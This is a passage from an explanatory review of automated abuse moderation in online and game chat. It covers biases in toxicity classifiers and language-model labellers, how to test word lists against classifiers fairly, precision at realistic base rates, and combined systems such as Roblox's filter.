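That older classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) Jigsaw developed it from its work with the Wikimedia Foundation on the Wikipedia comments and launched it in 2017. A website sent Perspective a comment and received a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion.

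*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of Perspective API to its price, its speed and Google's reputation, among other things. Publishers such as the New York Times used the API, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and eventually covered 18 languages.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February 2026, and it isn't helping existing users move to another service.

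When Perspective closes, researchers will lose a shared tool for measuring toxicity. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 50 that measured toxicity in online discussions and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements after the closure. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare future classifiers with it.

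The review also criticises a circular use of Perspective. Some researchers used it both to label a model's training data and to evaluate the model, so a model that had copied Perspective's mistakes would score well. A game company could make the same error by using its old filter's flags both to train a new classifier and to test it.

Perspective's scores were also easy to misread, because Jigsaw calibrated them on a set of comments of which half were toxic. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that set, the odds were 9 to 1. On Twitch, where about 2.4% of messages are abusive, the odds for the same score would be 9 × 2.4 / 97.6 = 0.22, or a chance of about 18%. Even a score of 0.99 would mean a chance of only about 71%. Other classifiers use different scales, so operators who replace Perspective have to choose a new threshold using their own labelled messages.

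### How a model relearns a word list

Early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Since just under 10% of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic.

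A word-count model gives "gay" a high weight if most of the training examples that contain the word are toxic, much as if a person had added it to a weighted word list. A transformer can take context into account, but training on the same data does little to encourage this because the word alone gives the right answer most of the time.

It took years for harmless sentences about gay people to stop receiving high toxicity scores in Jigsaw's own examples. In a 2019 presentation, Jigsaw showed that a simply trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82. A guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, gives scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man". A service with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only "I am a lesbian".

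The way a team collects examples can make the problem worse. If it finds abusive messages by searching for swear words, the training data will contain almost no abuse without swear words. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues mention a set of tweets in which a single author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A model could do well on such data just by detecting the words that person used most.

Enough harmless examples in the training data can prevent the error. Sabadin and colleagues point to results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences. The four classifiers in the original test handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. But they wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because the training data contained plenty of harmless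 swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

Commercial services still relied too much on single words in 2025. Hartmann and colleagues audited five services, including Perspective, using over five million queries. The services often used words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too many posts that argued against hate speech.

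### Dialect and the people who label

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the labellers as another possible source of bias. The best-known example concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in standard American English.

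*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) examined a set of tweets in which labellers had marked 98% of those in African American English as toxic, compared with 80% of those in standard English. This gap could partly reflect how the tweets were chosen. But when Sap and colleagues told labellers the likely dialect of each tweet, they were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, so at least some of the bias came from the labellers.

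Labellers' opinions also affect the labels. In a 2022 study that Sabadin and colleagues also describe, Sap and colleagues found that labellers with stronger racist beliefs rated African American English as toxic more often and anti-Black remarks as toxic less often. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to penalise speakers of a dialect and miss abuse against them.

Models in current use still make dialect errors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The number of harmless messages a service flags as a result depends on its threshold, as Ghimire demonstrates with an interactive tool.

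Labellers can reasonably disagree about whether a remark is an attack, but a majority vote gives the same label to a comment that six out of ten people call an attack as to one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore also trained models on the share of workers who had called each comment an attack. These models predicted that share much better than models trained on majority labels, and predicted the majority's verdict slightly better. Their scores are also easier to interpret, since 0.6 means that about six in ten people would call the comment an attack. A service could send comments with such scores to a moderator and act automatically only on higher ones.

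### What newer models still get wrong

Classifiers also miss abuse that contains no slurs, swear words or open insults, such as a claim that a person's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. All five services in Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit missed too much of this implicit hate, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better.

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether newer models do better. They used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to compare a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models from 2025. They used one set of sentences containing implicit hate and another of harmless sentences that look like hate, for example because they quote a hateful remark to reject it. The table gives the results in English and shows how well each system separates the two sets in English and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A separation score of 0.5 is no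 better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | Separation, English | Separation, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.54 |
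| Native-speaking labellers | – | – | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The toxicity classifier separated the English sentences barely better than chance, as one would expect if it had mostly learned which words look hateful. The larger guard models did much better. PolyGuard separated the two sets best but also flagged more harmless sentences than any other model, so its threshold of 0.5 was probably too low for this task.

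These error rates would be lower on ordinary messages, because HateCheck contains deliberately difficult sentences. The test may also be unfair to the guard models, which were built to check requests to chatbots. Two of the study's three authors work for Tuteliq, a safety software company, but they didn't test its products.

In Hindi, the larger guard models did no better than the small one, and in Arabic they did only slightly better. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic. Developers of a multilingual game therefore need to test a classifier in each language, because good results in English are weak evidence of how it will perform in the others.

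Reclaimed slurs remain difficult to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Members of the groups concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or hostile. The systems' agreement with these judgements ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use.

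The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the labellers assumed that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only the task. Most of the models also date from 2024 or earlier. Whether flagging a reclaimed slur is an error depends on the service's rules. Riot Games, for example, forbids slurs in any context.

More recent models can err in a less obvious way, by treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

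The word "you" is a useful clue to abuse, as Smokey's rules showed in 1997, but Haiku gives it too much weight. All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. The bias can distort research as well as moderation. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise as conversations went on, although it fell slightly according to the human labels. Yue and Vance didn't test game chat, but players constantly address one another there, often just to ask for help.

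### Attempts to fix the errors

The most direct remedy is to add the harmless examples that the training data lacks. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained words such as "gay", which enlarged their training data by less than 4%. They tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences about different groups. The chance that it scored a toxic sentence above a harmless one rose from 95.2% to 96.0%, and its results on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The improvement was modest, but it required almost no extra labelling because Wikipedia articles rarely contain abuse.

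TensorFlow's guide describes a different method, which penalises the model during training for giving different scores to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. This should work for words that someone has thought to include, but it is harder to apply to a dialect because dialects also differ in grammar and spelling.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to reduce dialect bias. A second model tries to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier is trained to recognise abuse while making that prediction fail. This substantially reduced false positives for African American English and had little effect on overall performance. The method doesn't correct biased labels, so a harmless tweet that a labeller marked as abusive still counts as abuse in training.

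Giving classifiers more of the conversation has had disappointing results. Jigsaw's *Research*, a list of its studies and datasets, includes a study in which adding the previous comment changed some people's labels but didn't improve the classifiers. When Yue and Vance gave Haiku the comment that each reply was answering, the false rise in toxicity along a thread grew. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two-thirds of the false rise, but a chat service could hardly rewrite every message this way, because doing so would also remove the clue that an insult is aimed at the reader.

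An operator using a language model can try to correct the policy instead of the training data. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompts of six systems, of which four improved and two got worse. One that improved was ShieldGemma, a Google guard model that estimates the probability that a text breaks the rules. After the change, its estimates fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and 0.06 for hostile ones, so it flagged fewer harmless posts but was more likely to miss real abuse.

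## Testing word lists and classifiers on the same chat

An operator choosing between a word list and a classifier needs to know how each performs on the same messages, preferably from the operator's own service. Few published tests make this comparison, and several use data that favour one method.

### What a fair test needs

The test messages should be a random sample of real chat, recorded before any filter removes the worst messages. Abuse is rare in such a sample, so researchers often collect messages by searching for abusive words instead. This overstates how well word lists work, because nearly every abusive message collected this way contains one of those words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives figures for a well-known set of tweets that combined word searches with random sampling. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known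 hate word, the set had only about 10 without one.

Searching also changes which kinds of abuse end up in the test. The *HateDay* (2024) dataset represents a single day on Twitter. For two-thirds of the 12 languages and countries examined, political hate speech was much more common in it than in academic datasets. Existing detectors did poorly on it, with many false positives and false negatives.

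Several people who play the game and speak the language should label each message. They should see the conversation before it but not what any filter decided. They will still disagree. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, found that 13.4% of the messages in labelled World of Tanks chat had the same text as another message with a different label. No filter that uses only the text can get both right. Another 2026 finding from the same data is that 40.2% of the messages were exact duplicates. If copies of a message are in both the training and the test data, a classifier can score well by memorising them, so the test messages should come from later matches than the training messages.

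The operator has to test every method on the same messages, and should set each threshold beforehand on a separate set. It helps to choose thresholds that give all the methods the same false positive rate, the share of acceptable messages they flag. Otherwise one method may seem better than another only because it flags more messages.

The operator should also count errors separately for each language and for messages that mention particular groups. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compared a word list called ETOX with several classifiers on transcribed speech. ETOX and Detoxify, an open classifier, both did worse when the speaker mentioned a group, which an overall score would not have shown.

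Finally, the sample must be large. If 1% of messages are abusive, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 of them. A filter that catches 80 of those has a recall of 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. If it also flags 10 of the 9,900 acceptable messages, its actual false positive rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.19%. To save work, the operator can label every message that at least one method flags, and only a random sample of the rest.

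### Why a 1% error rate can be too high

Suppose a service checks 1,000,000 messages, and 10,000 of them (1%) are abusive. A filter with 80% recall flags 8,000 of the abusive messages. The table shows how the filter's precision depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Abusive messages flagged | Acceptable messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
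| 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |

A filter that is right about 99% of acceptable messages is therefore wrong about more than half of the messages it flags. In general,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the recall, b the base rate and f the false positive rate. If 32% of the messages were abusive, as in one popular set of Dota 2 chat, the filter with a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 97%. Precision measured on such data says little about a service where abuse is rare, but the formula allows a rough conversion.

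### A word list against three classifiers

*Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) provides the most direct comparison on game chat. It tests CleanSpeak, a commercial filter based on keywords and patterns, against Perspective API and Detoxify. The messages came from comments on news sites and from two Ubisoft games, the shooter Rainbow Six Siege and the sword-fighting game For Honor. Two of the three researchers worked for Ubisoft.

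| Method | Rainbow Six Siege: precision | Recall | For Honor: precision | Recall | News comments: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSpeak | 67% | 29% | 66% | 39% | 25% | 68% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 24% | 73% | 38% | 84% | 61% |
| Detoxify | 63% | 30% | 66% | 50% | 70% | 76% |

The word list, CleanSpeak, did about as well as the classifiers in Rainbow Six Siege, but Detoxify did clearly better in For Honor. On news comments, three-quarters of CleanSpeak's flags were wrong. These comments average 55 words, which leaves more room for listed words. Training on comments from the same collection helped Detoxify on this test.

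All three missed at least half of the abuse in the games, but the test was partly unfair. More than a third of the abusive lines in Rainbow Six Siege were spam, which Perspective's toxicity score doesn't measure. The team also picked matches with a lot of chat or with reported players, so 32% of the lines were abusive.

On Dota 2 chat, none of the three methods found more than about 3% of the abuse. Their precision ranged from 11% to 29%, compared with 24% for flagging lines at random. The team attributes this to game slang and very short lines, but results this close to chance may also mean that the data or labels were faulty.

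The team trained its own model, ToxBuster, on labelled game chat, and it uses earlier lines of the match as context. Its published averages, such as 84% recall in Rainbow Six Siege, aren't comparable with the table's figures because they include harmless lines, which are easier to classify. ToxBuster correctly classified 54% of the insults and 56% of the hate and harassment, which still suggests a large improvement.

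Using the whole match chat raised ToxBuster's average score from 77 to 82 out of 100, a bigger gain than earlier studies got from adding only the previous comment. Training on one game also carried over to another. A version trained on Rainbow Six Siege scored 89 on For Honor, almost as high as one trained on For Honor itself (90), while one trained on news comments scored 76.

ToxBuster was much less useful when Yang and colleagues set it to raise few false alarms. At 90% precision, it found 67% of the spam but only 14% of the hate and harassment and about 1% of the insults.

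### Other evidence on word lists

*Machine learning and semantic analysis of in-game chat for cyberbullying* (2019) compared simple automatic rules with labels that people had given to game chat. The rules produced only 2 false positives for negative messages but missed 494 negative messages, including "teenager detected". A filter like this rarely blocks harmless messages but lets most veiled insults through.

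Word lists are very useful even when a classifier makes the decision. Noever (2018), in *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, tested 62 classifiers on Wikipedia comments using 28 features, such as grammar and emotion, and found that a simple list of bad words was the most useful feature.

A classifier can still find more abuse than a word list at the same precision. *Seamless* (2023) reports that the classifier MuTox improved recall by almost 30% over the word list ETOX on transcribed speech. But precision averaged only about 32%, which is too low for automatic penalties. People also speak differently from how they type in a match.

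Twitch's AutoMod behaves much like a list of slurs, although Twitch describes it as machine learning. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it over 107,000 comments from four datasets, and at its strictest setting it caught 22% of the hateful ones. The four filters they tested caught between 11% (hate about disability) and 19% (misogyny). AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the team sent them alone or mixed with 100 harmless ones, so it apparently ignored the surrounding chat. Language models given Twitch's guidelines did better on the same comments. But none of the comments came from Twitch, and two of the datasets consist largely of hate without slurs, so AutoMod may catch a larger share of the hate in ordinary chat.

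### Trained models and language models on Dota 2 chat

In 2025, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared newer methods on Dota 2 messages. The table gives their main results. The last two columns, derived from the published figures, show how often each method flagged acceptable messages and what its precision would be if only 1% of messages were abusive.

| Method | Learned from | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% abuse |
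|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, a small transformer | Dota 2 chat | 95% | 92% | 3.6% | 20% |
| Linear classifier | Wikipedia comments | 94% | 61% | 3.3% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions only | 83% | 91% | 9% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | Instructions only | 63% | 84% | 24% | 3% |

DistilBERT did best and was much faster and cheaper than GPT-4. But at this threshold and a realistic base rate, four out of five of its flags would be wrong. An operator would have to raise the threshold and accept lower recall.

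Giving GPT-4 five labelled examples lowered its accuracy from 91% to 83%. With examples chosen for their similarity to each new message, accuracy was 88% and recall rose to 94%, but precision fell to 75%. More guidance doesn't always help, so operators should test each change to the instructions.

The comparison was uneven. DistilBERT had trained on chat from the same game, and the linear classifier hadn't. About 45% of the messages in those two models' test were abusive, compared with 32% in the GPT models' test, which had only 100 messages. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 6 of the 68 acceptable messages, so its actual false positive rate could be from about 3% to 18%. Both GPT models are also long out of date. The researchers proposed a word list as the first stage of a combined system but didn't test one, so their results don't show how much DistilBERT improves on a good list.

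### Sorting World of Tanks chat into six classes

In a 2026 competition, 35 teams built systems to sort World of Tanks messages into six classes: harmless messages, insults, other offensive language, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism. The organisers ranked them by macro F1. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

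A class's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes, so a class with three messages counts as much as one with thousands.

| System | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winning system | 0.704 | not given |
| Guragain and colleagues: two transformers plus rules | 0.644 | 90.6% |
| Pulipaka: Llama 3.1, trained further on the game's chat | 0.623 | 88.0% |
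| BERT, an ordinary transformer, trained on the game's chat | 0.544 | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.413 | not given |
| toxic-bert, a general toxicity model | 0.315 | 75.2% |

Toxic-bert was less accurate than labelling every message harmless, which would have been right 81% of the time. Guragain and colleagues conclude that training a model on toxic comments from other websites makes it worse at judging game chat, because it associates ordinary game terms with abuse. That may be true, but they used the game's messages to train only a small part added to toxic-bert. Training all of toxic-bert, as they appear to have done with BERT, would have been a fairer test.

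A few messages in the rare classes could change the ranking. The test set of 5,375 messages contained only eight threats and three extremist messages. Pulipaka's system found all three extremist messages. Missing one would have lowered its macro F1 by about 0.03, which is more than the gap between third and fourth place.

The evidence for rules has the same weakness. Guragain and colleagues applied their rules only to the 6% of messages on which their two models disagreed, and macro F1 rose from 0.603 to 0.644. Accuracy rose from 90.59% to 90.62%, a net gain of one or two correctly classified messages. The rules may well have corrected a few serious cases, but the test included too few such cases to show how reliably the rules would correct others.

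If an operator only wanted to know whether a message was abusive, Pulipaka's system would find 84% of abusive messages and flag 7.6% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages were abusive, about one flag in ten would be correct. Nobody reported the score of a plain word list, so the competition doesn't show how much any of these systems improved on one.

### A language model on 20 million Twitch messages

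Fuchs and colleagues used Phi-4, an open language model with 14 billion parameters, to label 20.2 million chat messages, giving it the preceding ten seconds of chat as context. This took about 306 hours on four graphics processors, or roughly 18 messages a second. The messages came from 29,001 hours of streams, so the four processors could have kept up with about 95 average streams at once, but would have fallen behind whenever many chats were busy at the same time.

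The team used a simple list to mark common messages such as "hi" and "gg", along with messages from known bots, as harmless in advance, so Phi-4 did not have to process 14.4% of all messages. This takes almost no computation, but it also marks a sarcastic "gg" as harmless.

On 5,000 labelled messages from an existing dataset, Phi-4 had an F1 of 0.945, slightly above the 0.923 of a transformer trained for the task. On Twitch chat, its agreement with three game researchers averaged 0.53, close to the 0.55 among the researchers themselves. But the Twitch check covered only 100 messages, 50 that Phi-4 had called toxic and 50 that it hadn't, which is far too few to estimate recall. If 1% of the messages it did not call toxic were in fact toxic, it would have missed about 200,000 toxic messages, and a sample of 50 would probably contain none of them.

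The data also included only messages that Twitch and its moderators had left in the chat, so the study doesn't compare Phi-4 with AutoMod or a word list on the original chat.

### Where each method is strong

| | Word list and rules | Trained classifier | Language model with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per message | Under 1 millisecond | 35 to 100 milliseconds | About a second for older models used over the internet |
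| Cost per million messages | Almost nothing | $0.50 to $5 | About $1,400 for the models tested in 2025 |
| Explanation | The word or rule that matched | Usually just a score | A written reason, which may not be the true cause |
| Adding a new insult | Add an entry | Label examples and retrain | Edit the instructions |
| Context | Neighbouring words at most | Earlier messages, if trained on them | Earlier messages and the service's policy |
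| New language | Needs a list from fluent speakers | Usually needs labelled examples | May work at once but needs testing |
| Same message twice | Same result | Same result until retraining | Result can vary |

Word lists are most useful when an operator has to act quickly or explain a decision. If players start using a dead streamer's name to taunt people, a moderator can block the phrase within minutes. Senders can learn exactly which entry blocked their message, and a moderator can correct a mistaken entry without affecting the others.

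Word lists can also cover languages with too few labelled examples to train a classifier. *ReSeTOX* (2023) reports that ETOX covers 200 languages and Detoxify seven. Even in matches from mainly English-speaking regions, Perspective rejected about 13% of the Rainbow Six Siege lines because it didn't support their language. In World of Tanks, Cyrillic letters appeared in 6.9% of all messages and 22.6% of those labelled as hate and harassment. Guragain and colleagues' two models missed some rare swear words in these messages, so the team added a word list for them.

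Consistency is useful mainly because it makes errors easier to find. An operator can search for every message that a faulty list entry affected, but a language model's errors are more scattered. Phi-4 also failed to give a valid yes-or-no answer for 0.06% of the Twitch messages, about 12,000 in all, so a live system needs a rule for handling such cases.

Only the learned methods can make much use of context, which matters most for insults without swear words, friendly swearing, and threats that build up over several messages. A larger word list could catch an insult like "teenager detected" only by also flagging a lot of harmless chat.

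### How Roblox combines them

Combining methods can keep most of the speed of rules and small models if only the hardest messages go to a large model. Suppose a small classifier costs $5 per million messages, and the 2% with the least certain scores go to a large model that costs $1,400 per million. The total is $5 + (0.02 × $1,400) = $33 per million, and the other 98% of messages don't wait for the large model.

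Roblox's filter, which combines rules with small and very large models, follows this approach. Roblox trained the small models with the help of a larger one, and says they are good at finding banned words but bad at recognising language that is still changing. Very large models reason better but are too slow to check everything, and Roblox found that they often increased false positives. It therefore uses the very large models only when the small ones are uncertain.

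In this design, an abusive message that a small model confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the large model, so more computing power in the last stage can't fix the error. The operator should send a random sample of confidently passed messages to the large model or to human reviewers to find out how often this happens.

Roblox says the new system reduced missed cases of users sharing or asking for personal information, such as phone numbers and social media names, 20-fold. It didn't publish the underlying rates, so the share of missed cases could have fallen from 20% to 1% or from 2% to 0.1%. It also didn't say how many harmless messages the filter now blocks, and a lower threshold alone could have produced part of the improvement. The claim doesn't cover insults or threats, which are harder to recognise than a phone number.

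Roblox began rewriting profanity in March 2026, but only in chat inside games. It limits this chat to age-checked users in similar age groups and their approved contacts. The rewriting covers every language that Roblox's automatic translation supports.

Rewriting a message can mislead readers if the software changes its meaning, although Roblox reduces this risk by showing a notice that it has changed the text. Removing the swear word also leaves many insults intact. For example, "you're fucking useless" becomes "you're useless".

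### What an independent audit found

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, examined chat as players saw it. With two colleagues, they recorded 336 hours of video on public servers of four popular Roblox games in 2024 and 2025, covering the 9+ and 13+ age settings. Software converted the video into 2,040,839 lines of chat from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 lines (4.3%).

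The team divided the chat into conversations of 50 lines and used an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for unsafe ones. People read 440 of the conversations it had flagged and confirmed that 322 were unsafe. The confirmed cases included bullying, racist abuse, threats, sexual messages and requests for personal details. In one exchange, Roblox masked some words but left a racist comparison of a Black player to a monkey. In others, players asked children their age or address, or tried to move the conversation to another app.

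Most of the serious cases developed over several messages. Asking for someone's age or username may be innocent, but both requests together with flirting can be signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. A filter that judges each line separately will miss this pattern however good its word list is.

The audit doesn't show what share of abuse Roblox missed. On a test set, gpt-oss-120b found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 31% of its flags were right. The team also stopped reading each category once no new kinds of violation appeared, so it didn't measure how common the violations were. Some of the audit's examples are doubtful too. It lists "HELP IM DYING" as a sign of self-harm, although a player whose character is losing a fight could easily write the same. Since Roblox had hidden the masked words, nobody could check how many of the 88,273 lines it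 had masked by mistake.

All the recordings predate the filter that Roblox announced in March 2026, so the audit is not evidence for or against the 20-fold claim. Repeating it with the same method would be a useful test. Kaushik and Hasan recommend combining patterns and regularly updated word lists with language models that read whole conversations. They suggest using these slower models mainly on users the filter has already flagged several times, because a small number of users sent most of the harmful messages.

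### Choosing a method

A small forum can do well with a short word list and a language model, with a moderator making the decisions. If it gets 1,000 posts a day and 1% are abusive, a system with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate will flag about 18 posts a day, 10 of them innocent, and one person can read that many. Even at GPT-4's price in the 2025 comparison, checking 30,000 posts a month would cost about $42. Training a classifier makes little sense, because the forum would need months to collect enough abusive examples.

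A children's game has more reason to accept false positives in return for higher recall. It should check every message before delivery with a fast classifier and either a strict word list or a list of permitted words. It should also use a language model to check longer stretches of conversation for signs of grooming, and send suspicious ones to trained staff immediately. The strict filter will block many innocent messages, so the game shouldn't suspend players based on its flags alone.

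A large live platform needs a combined system with a classifier trained on its own chat. At 100 million messages a day, sending every message to a language model at $1,400 per million would cost $140,000 a day, while sending only 2% would cost about $3,300. The platform should set and test thresholds separately for each language and keep a word list for new slurs and emergencies. If 1% of messages are abusive, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 99,000 messages a day. Most flags should therefore only mask or hold a message, and the platform should require much stronger evidence before it penalises the sender.
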